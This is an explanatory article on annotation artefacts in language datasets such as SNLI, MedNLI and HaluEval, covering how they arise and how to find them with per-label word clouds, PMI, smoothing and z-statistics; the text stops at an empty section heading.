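# Annotation artefacts in language datasets: finding them with word clouds and token statistics, and measuring their effect on models

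## What annotation artefacts are and how they enter a dataset

An annotation artefact is a pattern that enters a dataset's text when the dataset is made and lets a person or program guess an example's label without doing the task. Suppose people often use the word "nobody" when they write false sentences for a dataset, but rarely when they write true ones. A program that only looks for "nobody" will then identify a fair number of the false sentences without understanding why they are false.

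A labelled text dataset is a collection of texts, each paired with the answer a model should give. Researchers train a model on one part and test it on the rest. Usually the same people wrote both parts in the same way, so an artefact appears in both. A model that has learned the pattern scores well on the test, which makes it look skilled at the task.

Much of what researchers know about artefacts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. The label is supposed to be impossible to determine without reading the premise.

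### How crowd workers wrote SNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, is the standard example. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, recruited about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and collected 570,152 pairs of sentences. Nearly all the premises were captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Each worker saw a caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions to serve as hypotheses for that premise. One had to be definitely true of the photograph (entailed), one possibly true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradictory).

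SNLI workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, whereas in many labelling jobs people judge existing text. Each worker wrote about 230 sentences on average, so any habit they had when writing false captions recurred in the sentences labelled contradiction.

The table shows the worked example from the instructions beside a set from the finished dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses that set to illustrate the workers' habits.

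| | Example in the instructions | Set from the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. | A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. |
| Entailed hypothesis | There are animals outdoors. | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Neutral hypothesis | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
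| Contradictory hypothesis | The pets are sitting on a couch. | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

### The workers' habits

Gururangan and colleagues counted which words appear disproportionately often with each label and inferred the habits that probably produced them. A worker could write a true sentence by making a specific detail in the caption more general, such as by changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, or a beach to "outdoors". Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and gendered words with gender-neutral ones. The entailed sentence about the loading dock does both, replacing one woman and two men with "at least three people".

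A neutral sentence needs a detail that the caption neither states nor rules out. Workers often supplied an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a superlative such as "first" or "favorite". They also added purposes or causes, as with the woman who sells bamboo sticks to provide for her family. This is why the word "because" is associated with the neutral label.

The quickest way to write a false sentence is to use a negation such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example, the word pair "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions.

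The other common way to contradict a caption was to give its people something incompatible to do, often sleeping. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, list ten frequent words that point strongly to contradiction in SNLI. Three of them are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps", and four more ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") deny that anyone or anything else is there. They explain that photo captions mostly describe activities, which a sleeping person can't be doing. One SNLI premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and all five people who judged it against the sentence "The man is sleeping" labelled the pair a contradiction. The same sentence would contradict almost any other caption with a man in it, so it gives away the label even without the caption.

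Poliak and colleagues point out that the procedure neither guided workers towards less obvious contradictions nor rewarded them for finding any. Bowman and colleagues did warn workers, on a page of frequently asked questions, against reusing one sentence for many captions, after seeing a few do it. Such a warning stops verbatim copying, but not the habit of writing contradictions about sleeping. Still, even the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent in SNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues take as a sign that each worker used several tricks.

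Workers' habits also affected the length of hypotheses. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (a token is a unit of text, here roughly a word), whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, although neutral sentences make up only about a third of the dataset. About half of the hypotheses with 5 tokens or fewer are entailments. Workers could write a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail, which lengthens the sentence, and could often write an entailed one by deleting words from the caption. The overlap in vocabulary fits this explanation, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Length matters less in MultiNLI, a later dataset collected in the same way from many genres of text. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the variety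 of genres may be the reason.

The worked example in the instructions may have caused some of these habits. Its entailed sentence, "There are animals outdoors", turns dogs into animals and a field into the outdoors, and drops the number two. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that the example primed the workers, but they did not test this by giving a second group of workers a different example. The use of "couch" may also reflect priming. In the portion of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak (2025) examined in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the word occurs 477 times, and 81% of the time the label is contradiction, as in the instructions. But putting people on a couch is also an obvious way to contradict a caption that places them outdoors, so some workers would surely have thought of it without the example.

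### Artefact, spurious correlation and shortcut

Writers often use these three terms loosely, but the differences matter for an audit. Annotation artefacts and spurious correlations are both properties of a dataset. Spurious correlation is the broader term, covering any statistical link between a feature of the text and the label that is not part of the task itself. If every true story in a news corpus came from one agency, the agency's name would correlate with truth in that corpus, even though no annotator had written or labelled anything oddly.

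A shortcut, by contrast, is a decision rule that a trained model has learned from a spurious correlation. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, repeats Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on benchmark data and fails on data from a different distribution.

A dataset can hold an artefact that a given model does not use. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for such a case in GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice items for training models to reason. The correct option in each item is a passage from a real document, and a language model wrote all the wrong options, so a model might learn to spot human prose instead of working out the answer. A classifier that saw only surface statistics, such as how rare the words are, could tell the two kinds of text apart slightly better than chance.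 Its AUC was 0.562. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

Xin then trained one small model on the original items and another on a version in which every option, right or wrong, had gone through the same rewriting. At test time she put one unrewritten wrong option among the rewritten ones, as bait. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original items and by 2.7 for the model trained on the rewritten ones. If the first model had learned to follow the trace, its accuracy should have fallen more than the second model's.

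That is weak evidence that models don't use the pattern. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and they scored 28% and 30% on ordinary test items, where guessing gives 25%. Models that have barely learned the task have had little chance to learn a shortcut either. Still, finding a pattern in the data does not show that a model uses it, so that has to be tested separately.

Deciding which correlations are spurious is harder, because that depends on what the task is supposed to be. Poliak and colleagues examined a dataset with hypotheses saying that experts, or a campaign, were sentient. Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge these without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from a habit of writing "nobody", since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language, even if it defeats the purpose of an inference test.

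TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, raises a similar question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that negation separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than any other surface feature. They concede that a negative answer is often appropriate when the question invites a misconception, but they still count the pattern as leakage because the form of the answers in a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about which are correct. That seems right for a benchmark, but it would be a poor reason to teach a model that denials carry no information.

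An example can contain an artefact and still be correct. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool, and a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of the sample, which contains too many entailments, contradictions and neutral sentences of the same few kinds. If "nobody" appeared equally often under all three labels, the sentence about the pool could stay unchanged, because the word would not help a model guess the label.

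Ordinary quality control misses artefacts because it checks each pair separately. Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of their pairs to four more workers each. At least three of the five labels, including the writer's, agreed for 98% of these pairs, and the majority label matched the writer's for 91%. This kind of check finds pairs with doubtful labels, but a stock contradiction passes it easily, probably more easily than a subtle one. The pattern appears only when someone counts across thousands of examples.

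### Physicians, individual annotators and language models

MedNLI, a clinical dataset, suggests that experts introduce artefacts too, not only hurried, anonymous crowd workers. Its premises came from the medical histories of intensive-care patients, and physicians wrote the hypotheses. As in SNLI, each premise received one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) found three writing habits similar to those in SNLI.

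One strategy was to replace a specific term with a general one, such as the drug clindamycin with "antibiotic". Of the pairs that fit this description, 45.2% are entailments, compared with the third expected if labels were evenly spread. Another was to offer a probable cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient in an altered mental state, and 57.8% of those pairs are neutral. The strongest pattern was what Herlihy and Rudinger call "everything is fine", in which the physician denied the condition or reported a normal finding, such as a normal heart rhythm. Of these pairs, 83.8% are contradictions. Intensive-care patients are rarely healthy, so a hypothesis that reports good health contradicts their records about as reliably as one that mentions sleep contradicts a photo caption. The length pattern does not appear in MedNLI, where the median hypothesis has 5 tokens under every label. An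 auditor therefore cannot assume that an artefact of one dataset will be present in similar ones.

A few prolific workers often write most of a dataset, and a model can learn patterns particular to each of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three datasets with BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. When they gave the model the identity of each example's writer, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be chance. The model could also often recognise the most prolific writers from their text alone, although it struggled on MultiNLI.

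Geva and colleagues then tested the model on writers whose work it had never seen. In OpenBookQA, where 84 people wrote all 5,457 questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on five groups of less productive writers than on a random split of the same size. Those writers could simply have asked harder questions. To check this for the most productive writers, the researchers moved 10 to 30% of a writer's examples into the training data and tested on the rest. If the examples were inherently hard, training on a few of them should barely help. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets, so the model had needed exposure to the writer's style. In MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed, and the differences between writers there seem mostly to reflect difficulty. MultiNLI had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, with the work more evenly spread, which may explain why its results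 differed.

Artefacts can also arise when a program generates the examples. A program built the NLI dataset FN+ by swapping single words in existing sentences. For the examples that were not to be entailed, it inserted a word that people had rejected as a paraphrase, and some results were barely English, such as "That is the way the system creations". Bad grammar thus became a sign of the label, which no list of suspicious words would have shown. Poliak and colleagues read samples of hypotheses that their classifier had labelled correctly without the premise. Of 50 entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, against 20% of 50 that were not entailed.

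Dataset makers now often have language models write the text, which is cheaper than hiring a crowd. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI instructions, including the examples, and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A classifier given only the hypotheses labelled the models' sentences far more accurately than the crowd workers' (86–96% against 72%). The models' sentences followed patterns similar to the crowd workers'. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" as the entailed sentence and "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the contradiction.

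The model-written datasets are more repetitive than SNLI. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set, which has only about 44,500 contradictions, and "sitting on a bench" is just as common in Mistral's. In an equally large sample of SNLI, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times. This is partly because SNLI combines the habits of about 2,500 people, who could remember having used a sentence before, while each request to a model started afresh. The prompt also left traces. "There", the first word of the entailed sentence in the prompt's example, is a give-away for entailment in the GPT-4 and Mistral sets but not in SNLI, and "catch" is a give-away for neutral in Llama's.

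Bad labelling did not cause these artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's pairs, slightly more than for SNLI. However, they used a single prompt and did not filter the output, and all three models date from 2023. Newer models with better prompts might write more varied contradictions.

A cruder artefact, answer length, appears in benchmarks for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Namjoo and colleagues report that in the question-answering part of HaluEval, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. Six surface features are enough to tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.973. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a similar result for HaluEval using a different method, a baseline that compares only the texts of the answers and scores 0.98. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from the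 question-answering part of HaluEval and inherited the artefact. MedHallu, which pairs the conclusion of a medical abstract with a model-written falsehood, has a subtler artefact. The same six features reach an AUC of 0.821 there, but word count alone reaches only 0.710.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model responds freely, so the link between length and hallucination may not come entirely from how the dataset was built. Even so, HaluEval's gap of 2.3 words against 11.2 makes it very easy to score well without checking any facts.

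How a model writes the wrong answers also determines which artefacts they contain. In the code portion of GooseReason-0.7M, Xin's surface classifier scored an AUC of 0.416, slightly worse than chance. When she read ten items by hand, every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as a "less than" sign flipped to "greater than". Two texts that differ by one token have almost the same surface statistics, so the classifier had almost nothing to tell them apart by.

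## Drawing and reading a word cloud for each label

A word cloud is a picture of the words in a collection of texts, with each word sized according to a number, usually its frequency. By drawing one cloud for each label, an auditor can quickly look over thousands of examples and pick out words that are prominent under one label but not under the others. These words may be artefacts, but a word cloud can't confirm that they are, and some common ways of preparing the text remove artefacts before the cloud is drawn.

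### The procedure

1. Split the examples by label. With SNLI, use only the hypotheses. Each premise received one hypothesis per label, so words from the premises occur about equally often under all three labels and would only dilute the differences.
2. Divide each text into tokens, and keep a record of every change made to the text, such as lower-casing.
3. For every word, count the examples under each label that contain it. A word that occurs five times in one example still counts once.
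4. Choose the number that will set each word's size. It can be the count itself or a measure of how closely the word goes with the label.
5. Draw one cloud per label, all on the same scale. If the software enlarges the top word of every cloud to the same size, a word from 60 examples can look as big as a word from 300 in the cloud beside it.
6. Compare the clouds and list the words that are large in one but small or missing in the others.
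7. Read a sample of the examples that contain each listed word, under every label.

Counting each word only once per example matters most when the texts are long. A single film review can mention Batman forty times, which a raw count would treat the same as forty reviews that mention him once. *Word Clouds as Common Voices* (2025) describes raw token frequency as brittle for interviews and instead weights each theme by how many participants mention it. Where a dataset records who wrote each example, an auditor can also count writers. Sixty contradictions about sleeping suggest a habit that the task encouraged if sixty people wrote them, but may only reflect one person's habit if they all came from the same writer.

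The last step catches mistakes that the clouds can't reveal. In *No More Distractions*, a course project on SNLI, Chen (2024) listed the tokens with the most lopsided labels, including "cat", which leaned towards contradiction. One of the model errors that Chen attributes to this token is on an example about a football player jumping to catch a ball, where Chen explains that the token came from "catch". The word may be a real give-away in other examples, because a cat is an obvious way to contradict a caption about a dog. The token's total includes both cases, so someone has to read the examples to separate them.

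### Preprocessing choices that hide artefacts

Analysts often delete stop words, very common words such as "the", "of" and "is", because they reveal little about a text's topic. Many stop-word lists include "no" and "not". *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2022) names both as words that predispose an example to the contradiction label, so deleting them hides one of the best-documented artefacts in NLI. Many lists also include "because", which goes with the neutral label in SNLI, and "some", which goes with entailment.

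Chen deleted stop words before counting and still found "nobody" under contradiction 99% of the time. From that result alone, a reader could easily conclude that the workers used only one word for negation. An audit rarely needs a stop-word list, because a word like "the" is likely to be about as common under every label, so a measure of association will shrink it.

Another common step reduces words to their base forms, so that "cats" becomes "cat" and "sleeping" becomes "sleep". This can make an artefact easier to see by combining the counts of related forms. Mishra and colleagues, for example, treat "sleep" and its variations as a single sign of contradiction, with a larger count than any one form has. But the step also removes the differences between singular and plural nouns and between verb forms. If workers wrote more plural nouns in entailed sentences because they had generalised "a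 dog and a cat" to "animals", a cloud of base forms would not show it. Anyone who suspects that plurals or verb forms reveal the label has to keep the original words, and drawing both versions takes little extra work.

Lower-casing involves a similar trade-off. "Nobody" usually opens a sentence, so without lower-casing its count is split between two spellings, and both appear too small in the cloud. But in the hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote for Proebsting and Poliak, the word that signalled entailment was "There" at the start of a sentence, and lower-casing would merge it with every "there" in the middle of one.

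Whole words are easier to interpret in a word cloud than subword tokens, the smaller pieces into which language models usually divide rare words. A rare plural may become a stem and a separate "s", so the stem looks singular and the "s" means nothing to the viewer. Subword tokens are still the right units for studying what a model receives. Digits and punctuation are worth keeping in the cloud, although many cleaning scripts drop them.

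### What a word's size should stand for

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hypotheses under each label, and "man" occurs in 300 entailed, 290 neutral and 310 contradictory ones, while "sleeping" occurs in 10, 8 and 60 respectively.

Sizing a word cloud by frequency can make informative words easy to overlook. In a contradiction cloud, the largest word, "man", is about five times as large as "sleeping" (310 against 60), but it is about as large in the other two clouds. A program that guessed contradiction whenever it saw "man" would be right 310 times out of 900, or 34% of the time, which is hardly better than the third it would get by guessing at random. The same guess for "sleeping" would be right 60 times out of 78, or 77% of the time.

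Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how many times more often a word and a label occur together than if they were independent. Since each label covers a third of this dataset, an uninformative word should have a third of its examples under contradiction. "Sleeping" has 77% there, which is 2.31 times as many, so its PMI is 1.21 (using base-2 logarithms). For "man" the ratio is 1.03 and the PMI is 0.05. In a cloud sized by PMI, "sleeping" would be about 25 times as large as "man", and "man" would be too small to read. "Sleeping" would also disappear from the entailment and neutral clouds, because its PMI with those labels is negative.

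PMI has a weakness of its own, which a third invented word shows. "Trombone" occurs once in the whole dataset, in a contradiction.

| Word | Entailed | Neutral | Contradictory | Share under contradiction | PMI with contradiction | Contradictions beyond an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 300 | 290 | 310 | 34% | 0.05 | 10 |
| sleeping | 10 | 8 | 60 | 77% | 1.21 | 34 |
| trombone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.7 |

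"Trombone" has the highest PMI of the three. Real datasets contain thousands of words that occur only once or twice, and these can fill a cloud sized by PMI. The simplest remedy is to leave out words below a minimum count. Another is to size words by the last column, the number of contradictions beyond what an even split would give, which favours words whose counts are both lopsided and fairly high. Neither replaces a significance test, which accounts for how lopsided a word's counts could be by chance.

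An auditor can also use size to show a word's count and colour to show its share under the label. "Man" would then be large and grey, and "sleeping" small and bright. *Word Clouds in the Wild* (Hicke, Goenka and Alexander, 2022) examined more than 500 clouds from journalism and the digital humanities and found that colour represented data in only 18% of the documents and was at least partly decorative in more than half.

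### Clouds built from a model's salience scores

All the weights so far come from counting. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, instead built clouds using salience, a score for how much each token contributed to a trained model's prediction. A high score may not prove that the model relied on the token. Researchers usually inspect these scores one example at a time, which is slow and can mislead if the examples are unusual.

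Ebert and colleagues trained BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 93% accuracy. They then took 2,500 test reviews that the model had classified as negative. For each review, they kept the salience scores of the five highest-scoring tokens and set the rest to zero, so that two reviews counted as similar if the same few tokens had mattered in both. They sorted the reviews into five clusters with k-means and drew a word cloud for each cluster, sizing each word by its average score across the cluster's reviews.

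Four clusters had expected top terms such as "terrible", "boring", "worst" and "awful". The fifth contained 5% of the reviews, and its top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". When the researchers read reviews containing these terms, they found ratings such as "3 out of 10" and "4 / 10". A model can label these reviews from the rating without understanding the rest of the text. Positive reviews had the same pattern, with ratings from 7 to 10. The researchers searched for such expressions and found them in at least 12% of all IMDB reviews, spread evenly across both labels and across the training and test data.

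The search found ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews, which also let the researchers measure how well the clustering had worked. In the digit cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a rating (a precision of 0.98), and the cluster held half of the 245 (a recall of 0.50). Most of the reviews with ratings that fell outside the cluster had at most one digit among their five most salient tokens.

For comparison, Ebert and colleagues clustered the same reviews by their words, weighted by PMI with the predicted label. The best cluster had a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.19. About 10% of the sample contained a rating, so that precision is barely better than picking reviews at random. They explain that "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its PMI with either label is low. The comparison is slightly unfair because it applied PMI only to single tokens. The phrase "3/10" is probably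 associated with negative reviews, and a count of short phrases might have found it without a model, but only if someone had thought to count phrases and keep the digits.

The result also depends heavily on how the researchers computed salience. They used the size of the gradient, roughly how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a token's representation. When they switched to Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, precision fell to 0.13 and recall to 0.16, about the same as for PMI. They also knew what pattern to look for, because two earlier groups had found the ratings by reading reviews. An auditor with a new dataset would have no known answer to check against, and so could not tell as easily that a salience method had failed.

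The same approach exposed a less familiar pattern in Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. A plot of the comments by salience contained a tight group of non-toxic ones that all began with "redirect talk:" followed by a title. These software-generated comments made up more than 1% of the test set. Neither "redirect" nor "talk" had a noticeable PMI with the non-toxic label.

Ebert and colleagues list patterns that their method can't detect, including those that depend on word order, text length or a token's position. It also can't detect when an NLI model uses only the hypothesis. Salience clouds might show that "sleeping" matters to the model, but not that the model ignored the premise when the word appeared.

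### Whether people can read such clouds

In an earlier system, *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), people read word clouds to identify which features of a text classifier to disable. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks, an older type that looks for short phrases. Each network had 30 internal features, and each feature responded to certain phrases of two, three or four words. FIND draws a cloud for every feature, showing the training phrases that activate it, with the strongest in the largest type. A person looks at the cloud and chooses the class it seems relevant to. If the network uses the feature to support a different class, FIND disables the feature and retrains only the final layer.

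Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged every cloud. In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, so that some features would be good and others poor, and ranked the features by the workers' scores. They measured performance by macro F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.710, and disabling the worst ten raised it slightly, to 0.743. The workers had evidently understood something about what the features did. The order was the same with Amazon product reviews, although disabling the worst ten lowered the score slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821.

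The third experiment is closest to an audit for artefacts. The task was to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions in which names and punctuation often reveal the group. The clouds for atheism were full of names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 on 20 Newsgroups fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but it rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate set of web pages about the two subjects, where those names did not help. In a dataset of clothing reviews without such obvious artefacts, the workers rejected six features, and the gains on other kinds of review were under one point.

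People did less well when an artefact appeared in the same cloud as relevant words. In the second experiment, one network classified biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and had learned to use gender as a clue. The researchers told the workers firmly not to treat gendered words as evidence for either occupation. They measured the gender gap by adding the absolute differences between each gender's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The workers' choices reduced this gap from 0.250 to 0.163. But the workers had kept features with phrases such as "his surgical expertise", because surgery is relevant to being a surgeon. One annotator then rejected every feature with prominent gendered phrases, and the gap fell to 0.118.

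On a dataset of abusive tweets, the workers' choices widened the gap from 0.232 to 0.303, and again many of the surviving features combined abuse with words for women. The annotator's stricter rule reduced the gap to 0.205, but macro F1 fell by 4 points.

An auditor looking at SNLI could make the same mistake as these workers. Names of newsgroup members stand out because they have nothing to do with atheism, but "sleeping" is a sensible word in a sentence about what people are doing, so an auditor who searches a cloud for words that look irrelevant will miss it. The auditor has to check whether each word's frequency differs between labels.

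The clouds must also represent the model accurately. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the first experiment with another type of network, a bidirectional LSTM, whose features are harder to summarise in a few words. Disabling the middle-rated features on Yelp then harmed the model more than disabling the best-rated ones, and the researchers suspect that their clouds did not reflect what the features did. Larger models are also harder to inspect this way, since a small BERT model has 768 features and the networks in these experiments had 30. The experiments don't show that the cloud format itself helped, because no group of workers saw the same phrases in a plain list.

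### What the eye gets wrong

Font size is a poor way to show quantities. *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds* points out that doubling a word's font size quadruples its area, and that long words take up more space than short ones at the same size. When frequency sets the font size in the invented example, "man" is set about five times as large as "sleeping" and covers roughly ten times the area, despite having five fewer letters.

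In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018) measured how much a word's shape misleads people about its font size. Across twelve experiments, 301 participants saw clouds with two highlighted words and clicked on the one in the larger font. In the most realistic test of word length, which used English words in a dense cloud, the font sizes differed by as little as 5%. Participants were right 99% of the time when the longer word was in the larger font and 87% when it was in the smaller. Once the difference reached 15%, they were right at least 97% of the time in both cases.

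In further tests, the effect came from a word's width, since the number of letters made no difference when the width stayed the same. Tall letters such as "h" and "g" had a stronger influence. With made-up words one pixel apart in size, accuracy fell from 97% to 68% when the smaller word had the taller letters, although such extreme contrasts are rare in English.

So people judge font size better than critics of word clouds tend to assume, and the bias matters mainly for words of similar size. It doesn't explain the problem with "man" and "sleeping". A viewer would correctly see that "man" is much larger, but would be misled because frequency was the wrong measure to show. Alexander and colleagues only asked which of two words was larger, but an auditor also wants to know by how much, which is hard to judge from a word cloud.

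A sorted list with a bar beside each word is better for that. Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017), in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, reviewed eight earlier user studies and concluded that people find words faster in simple ordered lists than in random arrangements, and that lists also convey the gist well. In one of the eight, people made decisions faster with bar charts sorted by frequency and preferred them. Felix and colleagues' own experiments found that the best design depended strongly on the task. Some viewers also don't know that font size in a word cloud stands for frequency. In a survey described in *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), this was true of 35% of men and 49% of women under 20 who used Wordle, a popular word-cloud tool.

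Comparing clouds is harder still, and readers have to do it when each label has its own cloud. Hicke and colleagues found that about a fifth of the documents they studied called for such comparisons. Most layouts put the same word in a different place in each cloud, so the viewer has to search for it. Putting each word in the same position in all three clouds would help, as would a table with one row per word and one column per label.

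Layout also matters because one habit may be spread over several words, none of them large. SNLI's workers, for example, could write a contradiction using "sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps" or "nap". Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues found in *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs* that people understood the underlying topics much better when related words were grouped in separate zones than in a standard Wordle layout. *StoryGem* (2025) gives each word a region whose area shows its frequency, then makes the lettering as large as will fit. In its user study, it did better than existing methods at tasks involving related words. Grouping would make a scattered habit easier to see, though neither design was made for finding artefacts.

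No layout shows the original sentences, however. "Nobody is" occurs only in contradictions in SNLI, but a cloud of single words shows "nobody" in one place and "is" in another. Clouds of two- and three-word phrases, like those in FIND, recover some of these combinations, but they contain many more items with smaller counts. Clouds also miss artefacts that aren't particular words or phrases, such as the longer neutral hypotheses in SNLI, the bad grammar in FN+ and the long hallucinated answers in HaluEval. A cloud with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

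The opposite error is to see a pattern in noise. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels and 5,000 words that each occur in six examples and have nothing to do with the label. The chance that all six examples of a given word are contradictions is one third to the sixth power, or 1 in 729. About seven of the 5,000 words will therefore occur only in contradictions by chance, and they will have the highest PMI possible. If "umbrella" is one of them, an auditor can easily think of a reason, perhaps that workers contradicted sunny photographs with rain. An auditor could do the same for almost any word, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that the pattern is real.

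Shuffling the labels helps show whether a word could stand out by chance alone. The auditor assigns the existing labels to the examples at random, redraws the clouds with the same settings, and repeats this several times. Any word that stands out in these clouds does so by chance, so if some are as prominent as the suspected artefacts in the real clouds, chance could have produced those too. It also helps to draw the clouds from one half of the dataset and check the suspected artefacts in the other half, since a word that was concentrated in one label by chance will usually not be concentrated there again.

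## Measuring how strongly each token predicts the label

After using word clouds to find suspicious words, an auditor needs to know how strongly each one predicts the label. The usual measures are the label share, PMI and the z-statistic. All three use the same counts, but they rank rare and common words very differently.

### Label share, PMI and smoothing

The label share, written p(label | word), is the fraction of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In the invented dataset from the previous section, p(contradiction | sleeping) is 60/78, or 0.77. In the same notation, the formula for PMI is:

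PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

If the labels are equally common, p(label) is the same for every label, so PMI ranks words in the same order as the label share. Both can rank rare words too high, as in the "trombone" example. "Vacationing", another invented example, occurs three times, always in neutral hypotheses, and its PMI of 1.58 is higher than the 1.21 of "sleeping".

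Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing. Before computing PMI they added 100 to every count, as if each word had occurred another 100 times under each label. With three labels, the smoothed share is

(count(word, label) + 100) / (count(word) + 300)

This gives 0.340 (103/303) for "vacationing" and 0.423 (160/378) for "sleeping", so "sleeping" now correctly ranks first. But "man", at 0.342 (410/1,200), also ranks just above "vacationing", and the order of those two is not meaningful.

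The right smoothing constant depends on the size of the dataset. Adding 100 to each count changes the results far more in a corpus of 3,000 hypotheses than in one of 550,000. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found "nobody" in 2,368 SNLI training examples labelled contradiction and in only 13 with another label. Smoothing lowers the share labelled contradiction from 99.5% to 92%, so the word stays near the top of the ranking.

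Poliak and colleagues used unadjusted label shares. They ignored words with fewer than five occurrences, took those with the highest shares, and sorted them by frequency, because a common word probably affects a classifier's overall accuracy more than a rare one. Both methods work reasonably well, but both require someone to choose a cut-off.

### The z-statistic

The z-statistic combines a word's share and its count in one number:

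z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in examples with the label, and p0 is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. The numerator is the gap between the two shares, and the denominator is the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce in n occurrences. A z of 8 means the gap is eight times that size.

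| Word | Label | Occurrences | Share under the label | PMI | Share after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vacationing | neutral | 3 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 78 | 77% | 1.21 | 0.42 | 8.2 |
| man | contradiction | 900 | 34% | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.7 |

A word can also be unusually rare under a label. "Sleeping" occurs in only 10 entailed hypotheses, which gives z = −3.8 for entailment.

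The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for small counts. If a word occurs three times, always in neutral examples, its z is 2.4, and the approximation gives a probability of about 0.7% that this would happen by chance. The exact probability is one third cubed, or 3.7%, about five times as high. For rare words, an auditor should use the exact binomial probability, which any statistics package can compute.

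The result also depends on p0, which should be the label's share of the dataset. That share is a third only when there are three equally common labels. Poliak and colleagues list give-away words for MPE, an NLI dataset. The most frequent word they list for contradiction is "sitting", which has that label in 51% of its 88 occurrences. With p0 set to a third, z is 3.5. But the most common label covers about 40% of MPE, and if that label is contradiction, z is only 2.1.

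The formula treats every occurrence as independent, so z = 8.2 overstates the evidence if a few workers wrote most of the sentences with "sleeping".

### Testing thousands of words at once

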